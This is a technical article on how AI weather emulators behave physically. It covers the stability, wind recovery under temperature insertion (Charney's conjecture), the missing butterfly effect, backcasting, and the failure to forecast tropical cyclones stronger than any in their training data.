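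Lehmann and colleagues offer an explanation for the stability. They added random noise to the starting state, as large as each variable's normal variation. SFNO and Aurora removed the noise within days and then produced realistic weather, while GraphCast and AIFS were severely disturbed. Aurora even recovered from a starting state made from a picture of a cat. An emulator that smooths its input at each step removes its own small errors before they can grow, but it also removes some real weather features.

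Aurora and SFNO generate new weather sequences rather than replaying past years. Lehmann and colleagues started both models from pure noise several times and got a different sequence of weather each time. They also compared each forecast day with its two closest days in the training data and found it about equally far from both. A copied day would be much closer to one of them.

Aurora and AIFS both moved to June conditions within days when given the weather of 1 January labelled as 1 June. Real air under June sunlight would take weeks to warm, and the sea would take months. The seasonal cycle in these runs follows the date input, with little sign that a heat budget governs it.

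Hydrostatic balance also does not guarantee a realistic climate. SFNO's winter Arctic stratosphere became 19–31 K too warm at 50 hPa and its polar vortex nearly vanished, yet D stayed in the normal range. Pangu-Weather cooled through the whole column, by 8.4 K at 850 hPa in the second year, and its 500 hPa surface sank by 152 m. The thickness formula gives a drop of about 170 m for that cooling, so the temperature and height errors were roughly consistent with each other.

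### Charney's conjecture

HADRIAN corrects heights that no longer fit the temperatures, while an older experiment leaves that correction to the model. Early weather satellites could measure air temperature but generally not wind. According to *Asymptotic behavior of the forecast-assimilation process with unstable dynamics* (2022), the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues conjectured soon after those satellites arrived that a continuous record of temperature would be enough to determine the wind.

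Under hydrostatic and geostrophic balance, a single map of temperature determines how the wind changes with height, but not the wind at the surface. A sequence of maps helps to determine the surface wind, because wind carries warm and cold air and only some winds could have produced the observed sequence. A model with the right equations should find those winds without being given them if its temperatures are repeatedly reset to the true values. Near the equator, geostrophic balance fails, so the winds must be inferred mostly from the sequence of maps.

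In 1969 Charney, Milton Halem and Robert Jastrow ran a two-level model of the global atmosphere for 170 days and treated the result as the truth. They then inserted its temperatures into a second run for 60 days, and the second run's winds moved towards the true ones at all latitudes. At low latitudes, however, this required temperature errors below about 0.25 °C, roughly a tenth of the limit at 49°N.

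Later work did not settle Charney's conjecture. In 1977, Michael Ghil and colleagues derived a condition for a simplified system under which the mass field and its history determine the wind, even at the equator. *On the Charney Conjecture of Data Assimilation Employing Temperature Measurements Alone* (Farhat, Lunasin and Titi, 2016) proved that coarse temperature data recover the wind in a simplified model of planetary-scale flow. But Halem and colleagues, using a more detailed NASA model in 2000, found that recovering tropical winds required unrealistically accurate temperature data. *Assimilation of nearly turbulent Rayleigh-Bénard flow through vorticity or local circulation measurements* (2017) calls the conjecture open for practical weather models and "not certainly true".

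### The experiment with emulators

Halem is also one of the three people behind *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, which repeats the test on FourCastNet V2 (SFNO), Aurora, GraphCast and Prithvi WxC, an emulator from IBM and NASA. Each ran freely for 30 days from 1 February 2023, long enough for its weather to lose all connection with the real weather. From day 30 to day 60 the experimenters overwrote one field every six hours, at every pressure level used, with the value from a reanalysis. This was ERA5 for three emulators and NASA's MERRA-2 for Prithvi WxC, which had trained on it. They then compared the errors in the other fields with those of a run left alone:

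C = 100 × (E_free − E_inserted) / E_free

E is the root-mean-square error, averaged over all pressure levels and over days 30–60. If the free run's wind error is 10 m/s and insertion cuts it to 6 m/s, C is 40%.

The study's headline figures are 52.2% for Prithvi WxC, 46.2% for Aurora, 42.6% for FourCastNet V2 and 20.5% for GraphCast. Each is an average of C over every pair of inserted and responding variables, in separate experiments with temperature, wind and geopotential, so it does not measure how well wind can be inferred from temperature. The scores relevant to Charney's question are in the second column below, and they are lower.

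| Emulator | Temperature inserted: eastward wind | Wind inserted: temperature | Temperature inserted: eastward wind at 500 hPa, 2°N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi WxC | 42.1% | 71.3% | 31% |
| Aurora | 38.6% | 68.9% | 52% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 18.0% | 55.4% | 6% |
| GraphCast | 11–35%, depending on level | 27.7% | −8.5% |

A free run is an easy baseline to beat. After a month, a realistic free run is unrelated to the true weather, and its squared error is twice that of forecasting the climatological average. An emulator that faded to that average after insertion would therefore score about 29% without recovering any wind. Some free runs are too smooth, which makes them harder to beat, while GraphCast's was drifting by day 40, which makes it easier to beat. Scores of 38–42% probably reflect real recovery, but FourCastNet V2's 18% can't be interpreted as recovery without a comparison against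 climatology.

Temperature affects height more directly than it affects wind, and three emulators did well on height. At the four latitudes sampled, inserting temperatures cut the error in 500 hPa height by 66–82% in Aurora, 41–68% in Prithvi WxC and 19–40% in FourCastNet V2. In Prithvi WxC, inserting winds cut the surface pressure error by 87%, compared with 39% for temperatures. This makes physical sense because temperature determines only the thickness of the layers, so something else has to determine the pressure beneath them.

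### GraphCast and the top of the atmosphere

GraphCast became unstable when the experimenters replaced temperature at all 37 of its levels. By day 60 it had a wind of 1,895 m/s at 50 hPa near the South Pole, and its wind and height errors were about three times those of the free run. Replacing wind or geopotential at all levels did not cause these problems. The instability went away when they replaced temperature only from 125 hPa down, leaving out the 11 levels from 1 to 100 hPa. Wind then improved at every level they saved.

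Height recovered less well. Even with the correction, GraphCast's 500 hPa height error was 53% larger than the free run's at 2°N and 162% larger at 14°N. An emulator that had learned hydrostatic balance as a rule should not make these larger errors when given perfect temperatures below 100 hPa.

The cause is unknown. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* suggests the pole, where all the longitude points of GraphCast's grid coincide. GraphCast's objective also gives the thin upper levels very little weight, so errors there add little to its training loss. Another possible cause is that GraphCast forecasts changes to the current state, which may also cause its false local sensitivity. Lehmann and colleagues retrained a small Aurora to forecast changes and it blew up after 72 days, but the same switch improved SFNO, so forecasting changes can't be the whole explanation.

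### How much the insertion test can show

The first replacement combines the temperatures of one day with the winds and heights of another. No map in the training data looks like this, and a weaker mismatch recurs every six hours. A failure could therefore mean either that GraphCast was never trained on such states or that it lacks the physics. Farhat, Lunasin and Titi's proof also assumes a gentler method that nudges the model towards the data. Repeating the experiment with a tenth of the correction per step, as HADRIAN does with heights, would help distinguish between these explanations.

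Success under such harsh conditions is more informative, but the evidence comes from a single start date and one run per emulator and setting. The tropical scores have an even narrower basis, since each comes from one circle of latitude over one month. Aurora's 52% at 2°N is large enough to take seriously, but the scores elsewhere don't reliably rank Aurora against Prithvi WxC.

The tropical result does not establish Charney's claim for all latitudes, although the study presents it as confirmation. Charney's conjecture concerns what the laws of motion allow, and an emulator may instead have learned which tropical winds usually accompany a given temperature pattern in the reanalysis. A further test hints that it did. When the experimenters added fresh errors of 0.7–2 K to the temperatures at each insertion, Prithvi WxC's score at 2°N fell only from 31% to about 27%, although the physics-based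 models had needed far more accurate temperatures in the tropics. This test is not proof, because errors that change every six hours partly average out.

The experimenters also planned to insert fields from CAMS, a reanalysis on which the emulators had not trained, to distinguish physical coupling from familiarity with the training data. They have not reported the results. CAMS would be only a partial check because ECMWF produces both CAMS and ERA5 with the IFS. Inserting MERRA-2 into the three emulators trained on ERA5 would be a harder test, because MERRA-2 comes from a different model.

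## The missing butterfly effect and forecasts run backwards

The insertion experiments push an emulator with large, repeated corrections. Other experiments start two forecasts from states that differ by less than any instrument could detect and measure how fast they drift apart. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grow fastest, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Emulators do not reproduce this behaviour, and in 2026 researchers proposed that its absence helps explain why emulators forecast so well.

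### Lorenz's finite limit

In ordinary chaos, small errors grow exponentially at a fixed rate. If they double every day, each tenfold cut in the initial error extends the useful forecast by 3.3 days, with no limit in principle. The three-variable system that Edward Lorenz published in 1963, the standard example of chaos, behaves this way.

In 1969 Lorenz proposed that the atmosphere has a harder limit on prediction. It contains motions of every size, from planetary waves down to gusts, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. Once an error is as strong as the small motions themselves, it spreads to motions about twice the size, and then to larger ones still. Better observations confine the initial error to smaller scales, but it spreads back to the larger ones very quickly.

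The limit comes from adding up the times for each step. In turbulence, the time τ that an error takes to spread from one scale to the next is roughly the time an eddy of that size takes to turn over. This depends on the energy E at wavenumber k:

τ ∝ [k³ E(k)]^(−1/2)

At scales below about 400 km, the atmosphere's energy falls roughly as k^(−5/3), so τ is proportional to k^(−2/3) and shrinks by a factor of 1.6 each time the scale halves. Suppose an error takes 12 hours to spread from 200 km to 400 km. It then takes 7.6 hours from 100 km to 200 km, 4.8 hours from 50 km to 100 km, and so on:

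12 + 7.6 + 4.8 + 3.0 + … ≈ 32 hours

Even with almost perfect observations, the error spreads to scales of 400 km within 32 hours and then grows as an ordinary large-scale error. If the energy fell as k^(−3) at every scale, each step would take the same time τ, so the total time would have no upper bound and there would be no limit to predictability.

The argument therefore depends on the energy spectrum. Rotunno and Snyder's *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008) gives the main objection to Lorenz's version. Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results with the −5/3 spectrum at the scale of weather systems, where the observed spectrum is closer to −3.

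Vonich and Hakim trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory guarantees an eventual loss of predictability but does not give its rate, and that the first estimates of the rate came from very simple models. More detailed models have since given longer limits of about 15–17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

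### Nearly identical forecasts in ICON and Pangu-Weather

The earliest test of whether an emulator reproduces the butterfly effect was made in 2023 and compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) reports that comparison again and extends it to five more emulators.

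Researchers testing for the butterfly effect look for a sequence of events known from earlier simulations. Tiny differences between two simulations grow first in thunderstorms, where the release of latent heat amplifies them, and within 6–12 hours the cloud fields no longer match. Gravity waves and the outflow from cloud tops then carry the differences outwards, and the winds adjust towards geostrophic balance. After that, the differences grow along with the large weather systems, and after about two weeks even the planetary waves differ. Errors in today's forecasts start out too large to go through the early stages, which begin to dominate only when the starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size.

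Selz and Craig started their forecasts on 26 June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America. They took five samples of the uncertainty in ECMWF's analysis, shrank them to 0.1% of their size, and ran one forecast from each. They measured the spread by the difference kinetic energy (DKE), the variance of the wind across the five forecasts:

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

In ICON, on a 2.5 km grid that can simulate large thunderstorms directly, the DKE grew by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours. Growth then slowed, and after about two days the DKE doubled roughly once a day. In Pangu-Weather, growth was slow from the start.

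They also varied the size of the initial differences from 100% down to 0.1% and ran each forecast for 45 days, this time using ICON on grids of 20 km or coarser. They counted a forecast as useful until its DKE reached a quarter of its final level. In ICON, the useful period lengthened steadily as the differences shrank to 10%, then more slowly, and levelled off at 12–13 days. In Pangu-Weather, it kept lengthening at the same rate down to 0.1%. Taken at face value, the Pangu-Weather result would mean that better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely.

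### Six emulators on six tests

The 2026 study added Aurora, FourCastNet V2 (SFNO), GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast. GenCast normally draws new random numbers for each forecast, which would hide the effect of a tiny difference in the starting state, so Selz and Craig gave all five forecasts the same random numbers. The results depended partly on the hardware.

| Test | ICON | Pangu-Weather, Aurora; FourCastNet V2 and NeuralGCM on a CPU | GraphCast, GenCast; FourCastNet V2 and NeuralGCM on a GPU |
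|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first 12 hours | Very fast | Slow, or a slight decrease | Faster, but by widely varying amounts |
| Where the differences grow | Where rain falls | Where they grow in an ordinary ensemble | Almost everywhere, as noise |
| Correlation with the pattern in an ordinary ensemble | About 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Varies |
| Scale of the largest differences | Moves to the smallest scales first | Moves straight to larger scales | Some movement to smaller scales |
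| Share of early growth due to diverging winds | Above 50% | 30–40% | Varies, but below 50% |
| Limit as initial differences shrink | 12–13 days | None | About 15–17 days in GraphCast and NeuralGCM, unclear in the others |

The emulators in the last column seem to pass some of the tests, but numerical noise caused their early growth. GPUs often calculate with reduced precision, and the rounding errors can be larger than the differences under study. When Selz and Craig ran the models on a CPU, the early growth disappeared in FourCastNet V2 and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's spread fell about fivefold. They could not run GenCast on a CPU. The DKE should also grow until it reaches twice the energy of the flow itself, as it would for two unrelated flows, but at small scales the noise stopped growing at least ten times below that level.

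Coarse output does not fully explain the emulators' failure. ICON on an 80 km grid is about as smooth as most of the emulators, yet it reproduced all six features at least roughly. NeuralGCM failed even though it uses a numerical solver for the large-scale flow. However, the evidence comes from a single start date, and the reference is also a model, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere.

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran 50 forecasts each with FourCastNet 3, AIFS ENS, GenCast and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM from the same June date, and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In all four emulators, the largest differences between forecasts moved towards larger scales over time, as they should. They conclude that the emulators struggle to reproduce the fast early growth at small scales, but only the NeuralGCM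 forecasts test this, because at a wavelength of 400 km the other three emulators started with as much spread as ECMWF's ensemble, which was already at its maximum. NeuralGCM's spread started more than ten times lower and fell instead of growing. All these forecasts have ordinary uncertainty, so they do not test the butterfly effect in the strict sense.

### Predicting yesterday from today

Hassanzadeh and colleagues approached the same puzzle by training networks to run backwards, which they call backcasting. They kept the architecture, data and loss function but swapped the input and the target, so the network computes yesterday's weather from today's. Feeding its output back in produces estimates for earlier days.

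A physics-based model cannot do this. The simplest illustration is heat spreading along a bar. A temperature wave with wavenumber k fades as exp(−κk²t), where κ is the diffusivity, so fine detail disappears first. With time reversed, the sign of the exponent flips and the wave grows as exp(+κk²t). A rounding error of size ε then swamps the calculation after a time

t = ln(1/ε) / (κk²)

Halving the wavelength makes this happen four times sooner. On a fine grid the calculation fails almost at once.

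Chaos makes forecasts even harder to run backwards. Lorenz's 1963 system stretches small errors at a rate of 0.91 in one direction and squeezes them at a rate of 14.57 in another. In reverse, the squeezing becomes stretching, so errors grow at 16 times the forward rate. The system also moves away from its attractor, the set of states to which it normally returns. The atmosphere loses energy to friction and mixing at every scale, so it should be at least as hard to run backwards.

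The backward networks were nevertheless skilful. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one forward and one backward network, with an architecture based on Pangu-Weather, on ERA5 at 1° resolution with 24-hour steps. They measured skill by the correlation between the predicted and actual departures of the 500 hPa height from its normal value, for which 0.6 is the usual threshold. The forward network stayed above this threshold for 9.1 days and the backward one for 6.5. Networks trained on output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model, gave the same qualitative result with three different architectures, including a diffusion model. Among those with 24-hour steps, the forward networks stayed skilful 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as the backward ones.

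A network that backcasts does not run the laws of motion in reverse. It has seen only states that the atmosphere actually visits, so it estimates which of them most plausibly came a day earlier. The loss of fine detail in the training data also helps. Consider a quantity x that relaxes towards zero while random kicks η push it away:

dx/dt = −ax + η

A record of this process looks statistically the same when played backwards, so its past is exactly as predictable as its future. Without the random kicks, the reversed equation blows up. When a record omits fast, small motions, the remaining large-scale flow behaves partly as if it were kicked at random, which makes it more nearly reversible.

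The remaining gap between forecasts and backcasts then measures how much irreversibility the data still contain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues predicted that the gap would be widest in the tropics, where heating and thunderstorms are strongest. In the ERA5 networks with 24-hour steps, forecasts of the wind at 250 hPa stayed skilful 1.9 times as long as backcasts in the tropics and about 1.4 times as long outside them. The same pattern held in the PlaSim networks at 250 hPa but not consistently at 850 hPa. In early trials, long backward runs became unstable or unphysical, as irreversibility implies, but much more slowly than a numerical solver's would.

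In further butterfly tests, PlaSim amplified the smallest differences by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but none of the networks trained on its output did. Errors should grow even faster in the backward networks, but they grew at nearly the same rate as in the forward ones.

### A small system with nothing left out

No record of the real atmosphere includes every scale, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues turned to a system whose complete state they could store. The two-scale Lorenz 96 model has 8 slow variables X, which stand for the large-scale weather, and 256 fast variables Y, with 32 attached to each X:

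dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + F − (hγ/β) Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ

dYᵢⱼ/dt = −γβ Yᵢⱼ₊₁(Yᵢⱼ₊₂ − Yᵢⱼ₋₁) − γYᵢⱼ + (hγ/β) Xᵢ

The products of neighbouring variables mimic wind moving air around, F supplies energy, and the terms −Xᵢ and −γYᵢⱼ remove it. With γ = 10, the fast variables lose energy ten times as quickly as the slow ones. By convention, one time unit corresponds to about five days of weather, so the solver's step of 0.005 units is about 36 minutes and the 10 million stored steps cover nearly 700 years.

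They trained 12 networks. Half ran forwards in time and half ran backwards. Half took only X as input, and half took both X and Y. Each network's time step was 1, 5 or 10 solver steps (36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours). All 12 had seven hidden layers of 1,024 units and were trained to minimise squared error.

The forward network trained on X alone with 6-hour steps behaved like the weather emulators: it forecast accurately, the matching backward network was skilful, and differences between forecasts grew at the same rate however small they were. At the other extreme, with both X and Y and 36-minute steps, the backward network blew up, as the reversed equations do. Tiny differences between the forward network's forecasts grew very fast, at first even faster than in the true system. But this forward network's forecasts of X after 4.5 days were about seven times worse than those of the network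 trained on X alone.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain the gain in accuracy by error growth. They measured how fast an extremely small error grows in X, which converts to these doubling times:

| System | Doubling time of tiny errors in X | Error in X after one step |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 3.8 hours | – |
| Network trained on X and Y, 36-minute steps | 3.1 hours | 0.038 |
| Network trained on X only, 36-minute steps | 27 hours | 0.0056 |
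| Network trained on X only, 6-hour steps | 30 hours | 0.048 |

In the true system, the fast variables drive the growth of errors in the slow ones. A network trained without the fast variables learns their average effect on the slow ones, but not how they amplify errors. Conventional models represent that average effect through hand-written parameterisations, which are a major source of error. On this account, emulators forecast well because they implicitly learn better parameterisations and leave out the motions that make errors grow fastest.

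The last column of the table weakens the accuracy part of this argument. After a single 36-minute step, the network given both X and Y was nearly seven times less accurate on X than the network given only X. An ideal network would have done at least as well with the extra information. This one probably did worse because it had to predict 264 numbers instead of 8 with hidden layers of the same size, and the slow variables made up only 3% of its training objective. Part of the loss of accuracy may therefore come from the harder training task. The slower growth of tiny errors is better established, because it depends on how each network responds to small changes and not on how accurate its forecasts are.

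### Pangu-Weather in hourly steps

The four official Pangu-Weather networks allow a similar comparison on real weather, because they use different time steps (24, 6, 3 or 1 hours) but share the same data, grid and kind of loss. Forecasts normally combine them, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one separately, from 24 start dates with 16 slightly different starting states per date.

With 24-hour steps, differences grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their size. As the steps shortened, the smallest differences grew faster, and with 1-hour steps the growth approached that in ICON. The differences also developed in the right order, growing fastest and peaking first at small scales, then filling in the larger scales. But the forecasts got much worse, with the 24-hour network staying skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days.

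Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour network has the real butterfly effect. At the smallest scales, its forecasts come to differ from each other more than two unrelated days in ERA5 do, so it is generating variability that its training data barely contain. Unlike in ICON, the fastest early growth did not consistently coincide with rain. The network can also produce unphysical weather poleward of 60°, so they left those latitudes out of their main measure of growth. They ruled out the GPU noise that made earlier tests misleading by showing that forecasts run in full single precision with no initial difference remained identical.

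Their own Lorenz 96 results are a reason for caution, because shortening the time step did not restore butterfly-like error growth in a network given only the large-scale variables, X. ERA5 leaves out most thunderstorm-scale motion, so by analogy the 1-hour Pangu-Weather should not have shown this growth either. Either the small scales that ERA5 does resolve are enough to produce it, or some of the growth is instability in the network.

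A simpler possible cause of the loss of skill is the number of passes. The 24-hour network reaches day 9 in nine passes, while the 1-hour network needs 48 to reach day 2. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) reports that a second network could distinguish one-hour forecasts from real weather after a single step, even when they looked realistic to an expert. Each later step then starts from a state slightly unlike anything in the training data, and the errors compound. This could account for much of the fall from 9.3 to 2.0 days without the butterfly effect. It does not explain as easily why two forecasts from the same network separate faster when they start closer together. Retraining the 1-hour network on its own output would test the explanation. If the network regained its skill but kept its fast error growth, the supposed trade-off between realism and accuracy would largely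 disappear.

### Averaging, assimilated data or coarse-graining

The missing butterfly effect has three main explanations. The loss function may reward averaging, the training data may contain errors from data assimilation, or the data may leave out too many scales and variables, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues call coarse-graining.

Selz and Craig attribute the missing butterfly effect to the loss function combined with errors in the training data. The errors in an ERA5 map are about a thousand times as large as the perturbations in their main test. A network trained on such maps can at best predict the conditional mean over all the true states consistent with its input, and that mean hardly changes when the input changes by 0.1%. This would explain why size and architecture made little difference in their tests. They suggest that an emulator might learn the effect from a long, detailed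 simulation, because the simulation's states are known exactly.

The PlaSim experiment is a modest version of this proposal. Its training data come from a simulation with no data assimilation, and the emulators still failed to reproduce the butterfly effect that PlaSim itself has. Emulators can therefore miss the effect without assimilation errors in their training data, although such errors may well contribute in emulators trained on ERA5.

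Averaging is harder to separate from coarse-graining. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that all 12 Lorenz 96 networks minimised squared error, yet those with nearly complete data developed butterfly-like growth. This shows that squared error does not remove the butterfly effect on its own, but averaging could still be how incomplete data remove it. In a deterministic system, each complete state has exactly one future, so there is nothing to average and minimising squared error leads to the true equations. When Y is missing, many futures are possible and the loss pushes the network towards their mean.

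The diffusion models are a better test because they do not average. GenCast and the PlaSim diffusion model did not amplify tiny differences either. But every forecast in those experiments used the same random numbers, which in a diffusion model represent whatever the input leaves out. With different random numbers, two forecasts from identical starting states separate immediately. A generative emulator therefore has limited predictability, but the limit comes from randomness whose size the model learned from its training data. It would not show how much forecasts could improve with better observations.

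Coarse-graining fits the most results, but the term covers the loss of spatial scales, time steps and variables. PlaSim's emulators trained on the model's own grid, with cells about 300 km wide, so their data contained nearly every spatial scale that PlaSim has. The data mainly lacked the steps between samples, since PlaSim takes a step every 20 minutes and its emulators take one every 6 or 24 hours. In Lorenz 96, the missing fast variables mattered more than the length of the step. Training a PlaSim emulator on 20-minute steps, with every variable the model carries forward, would show whether finer time resolution is enough to reproduce the butterfly effect.

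### How much past weather a forecaster needs

Before neural networks, the obvious way to forecast from records alone was to find the past day most like today and see what followed. *The prediction of future from the past*, a physics paper on this method, calls it the most straightforward approach when the physical laws are unknown. Lorenz coined the term "analogue" for such matching days, according to Platzer and Chapron, and used how quickly they diverged to estimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

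Good analogues proved very rare. A global weather map has many independent features, and the chance of matching all of them falls exponentially with their number. If one past day in ten matched today closely enough in any given feature, only one in 10³⁰ would match in 30 of them. In a 1994 study of analogues, Huug van den Dool estimated that forecasters would need about 10³⁰ years of data to find a good global match.

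Emulators need only about 40 years of training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues give several reasons. An analogue forecast copies the nearest past case, whereas a network fits a smooth function through all of them and can interpolate. A network can also learn from similar weather in other regions, so it does not need a match for the whole globe. Selz and Craig similarly suggest that emulators combine local analogues. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also propose their own explanation, that a less exact match is good enough if the system the network learns amplifies errors slowly. None of the experiments measures how much each reason contributes.

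Selz and Craig use the same reasoning to explain why the butterfly effect is difficult to learn. A network would need pairs of past states that are almost identical, at least locally, to learn how tiny differences grow. Forty years of weather contain far fewer such pairs than the rough matches that are enough for a ten-day forecast.

### Learning weather as a video

Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether emulators learn the dynamics of the atmosphere or only its evolution, "the way one learns a video". Skilful backcasts seem to support the second view, because a video plays backwards as easily as forwards. They reject this interpretation for two reasons. First, earlier tests, including those that introduced artificial disturbances into Pangu-Weather, found that emulators do learn aspects of the dynamics. Second, in Lorenz 96, the same architecture learned an arrow of time when the data were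 complete, which suggests that the limitation comes from the training data.

Even with ordinary emulators, backcasts lose skill sooner than forecasts. But the argument from Lorenz 96 concerns what such a network could learn from complete data, which nobody has for the atmosphere. An emulator trained on 24-hour snapshots of ERA5 has learned the behaviour of a system that is smoother, more reversible and more predictable than the real atmosphere. It can still get large-scale winds, waves and storms right.

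Whether this is a fault depends partly on how strongly small scales affect large ones in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim take GraphCast's month-long forecasts as a sign that this influence is weak. If so, an emulator loses little by lacking the butterfly effect. They also tested how errors grow in GraphCast by adding random noise, about a quarter as large as the error in ECMWF's analysis, to its height field. The resulting differences first shrank, then doubled about once a day from day 3 onwards, without the fast early growth seen in high-resolution models.

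The month-long forecasts are weak evidence that small scales matter little, because the search may have adjusted the starting state to account for the effect of small motions, just as it seems to have compensated for some of GraphCast's own errors. Selz and Craig consider conventional models more reliable on this question, because the emulators disagree with one another and their early error growth has no consistent physical explanation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reply that an emulator isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a numerical model, since numerical models also have known faults.

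The dispute has had little practical effect on everyday forecasting so far. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the largest initial errors were at the longest wavelengths, so errors in the large-scale flow may often limit forecasts before errors growing from the smallest scales do. Selz and Craig find no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms current forecasts. They note possible exceptions, such as large thunderstorm outbreaks over North America and hurricanes that turn into mid-latitude storms, after which forecasts for regions downstream sometimes fail badly.

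The omission matters more for other uses. Ensemble forecasts several weeks ahead depend on differences growing at a realistic rate. Climate emulators may have the greatest difficulty, because developers often train them on data averaged over a day or over cells 100 km wide. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compare this averaging with the accepted practice of removing sound waves from the equations in physics-based models, which developers do because sound waves take computing time to simulate and hardly affect the weather. Averaging is a much bigger simplification, because the motions it removes include those that make clouds and heavy rain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that the same gap may explain why emulators struggle with storms stronger than any in their training data.

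## Hurricanes and rainfall stronger than anything in the training data

The clearest evidence that emulators struggle with such storms comes from an experiment that removed the strongest tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) from the training data. A physics-based model can simulate a Category 5 storm, the top class on the five-step wind scale, without examples of one, because its equations for evaporation, condensation and pressure are the same for strong and weak storms. An emulator that had learned those relations from weak storms should be able to forecast strong ones too.

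### Training without major hurricanes

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this on the original FourCastNet, which forecasts 20 variables in six-hour steps. They trained it from scratch on five versions of the ERA5 record for 1979–2015:

| Training set | Maps left out |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| noTC | All with sea-level pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics |
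| Rand | As many as in noTC, chosen at random from maps without such a low |
| noWP | Those with such a low in the tropical western Pacific |
| noNA | Those with such a low in the tropical North Atlantic |

In ERA5, 988 hPa is close to the median pressure of Category 3 storms, so the noTC set lacks most storms of Categories 3–5. The noTC set is also a quarter smaller than the full record. The Rand set is equally small but keeps the strong storms, so it serves as a control for size. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set from different random weights, and each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four GPUs.

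Sun and colleagues tested their networks on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which they call Category 5. For each storm and training set, they ran five networks from 51 slightly different starting states, producing 255 forecasts.

### A floor near 980 hPa

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour (140 km/h) in 24 hours. The Full and Rand networks forecast this growth about a day late, and Lee's central pressure fell below 970 hPa in nearly all their forecasts. Every noTC forecast weakened Lee at first. The storm then recovered slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, compared with a minimum of about 960 hPa in ERA5, according to a summary by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues in *SIAM News*.

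The pattern held across the 20 storms. When the noTC forecasts began a day before a storm passed 988 hPa, they had some skill on the first day. The deepening then slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecasts began a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, the networks weakened it back towards the range in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the network was becoming unstable.

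Ordinary scores did not reveal the problem, because the noTC networks did about as well as the Full ones on global and tropical weather, on Category 1–2 storms, and on the tracks of the strongest storms, which depend mostly on large-scale winds.

The noTC data contained very low pressures, because the pressure in mid-latitude winter storms often falls below 988 hPa. But those storms grow by a different mechanism from tropical cyclones. Wind speed in the tropics rises steadily as the pressure drops below 1,000 hPa, whereas very low pressure in the middle latitudes often comes with light winds. A network can therefore learn little from winter storms about how a hurricane strengthens.

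### Storms from another ocean

The networks trained without strong storms from only one ocean basin did much better in that basin. Both noWP and noNA forecast strengthening for every test storm in the affected basin, and in many cases the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hPa. noWP did about as well as the Full networks on three of the 13 western Pacific storms.

Sun and colleagues found this surprising because a network's inputs, such as the shape of the land, indirectly reveal location. The network could have learned separate rules for each ocean, but evidently did not. Both still performed worse than the Full networks, which Sun and colleagues think may be because they had fewer strong storms to train on. That explanation is more plausible for the western Pacific, which accounts for about 51% of the storms removed in noTC, than for the Atlantic, which accounts for only 9%. For the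 Atlantic, the transfer itself was probably incomplete.

### Gradient-wind balance

Sun and colleagues also checked gradient-wind balance, the relation that Pasquini and colleagues used near the centre of the windstorm Poly, in which the pressure gradient balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces together. It holds approximately above the lowest kilometre or so. For a pressure surface of height Z it reads:

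g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

At 20° latitude, a wind of V = 40 m/s around a hurricane's centre, at a distance of r = 50 km, gives a centrifugal term V²/r of 0.032 m/s² and a Coriolis term of only 0.002 m/s². To balance the two terms, the pressure surface must slope by about 3.5 m per kilometre. The geostrophic formula, which leaves out the centrifugal term, gives a wind of about 680 m/s for that slope.

In ERA5, the Category 5 storms satisfied the balance at 500 hPa at every distance from the centre, but in the forecasts it broke down within about 200 km of the centre. The wind implied by the height field was roughly as strong as the forecast wind, but it peaked too far out. The Full networks, which forecast the storms' growth fairly well, were no better balanced than the noTC ones, so lack of balance does not explain why noTC failed. Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing balance would fix the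 problem.

Smoothing would produce some of this imbalance by itself. Gradient-wind balance depends on the square of the wind speed, so the average of two balanced storms is not balanced. For example, winds of 20 and 40 m/s average 30 m/s, whose square is 900, but the average of their squares is 1,000. The result may also not apply to every emulator, since Bris stayed closer to this balance in Poly than a physics-based model did.

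### Dubai's rain of April 2024

On 16 April 2024 a storm flooded parts of the United Arab Emirates. *On the role of sea surface temperature variability in southern Arabian Peninsula* (Halder, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports 142 mm of rain in Dubai and 254 mm in Al-Ain. ERA5 has 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square around Dubai. The highest such value in the emulators' training data was 33 mm.

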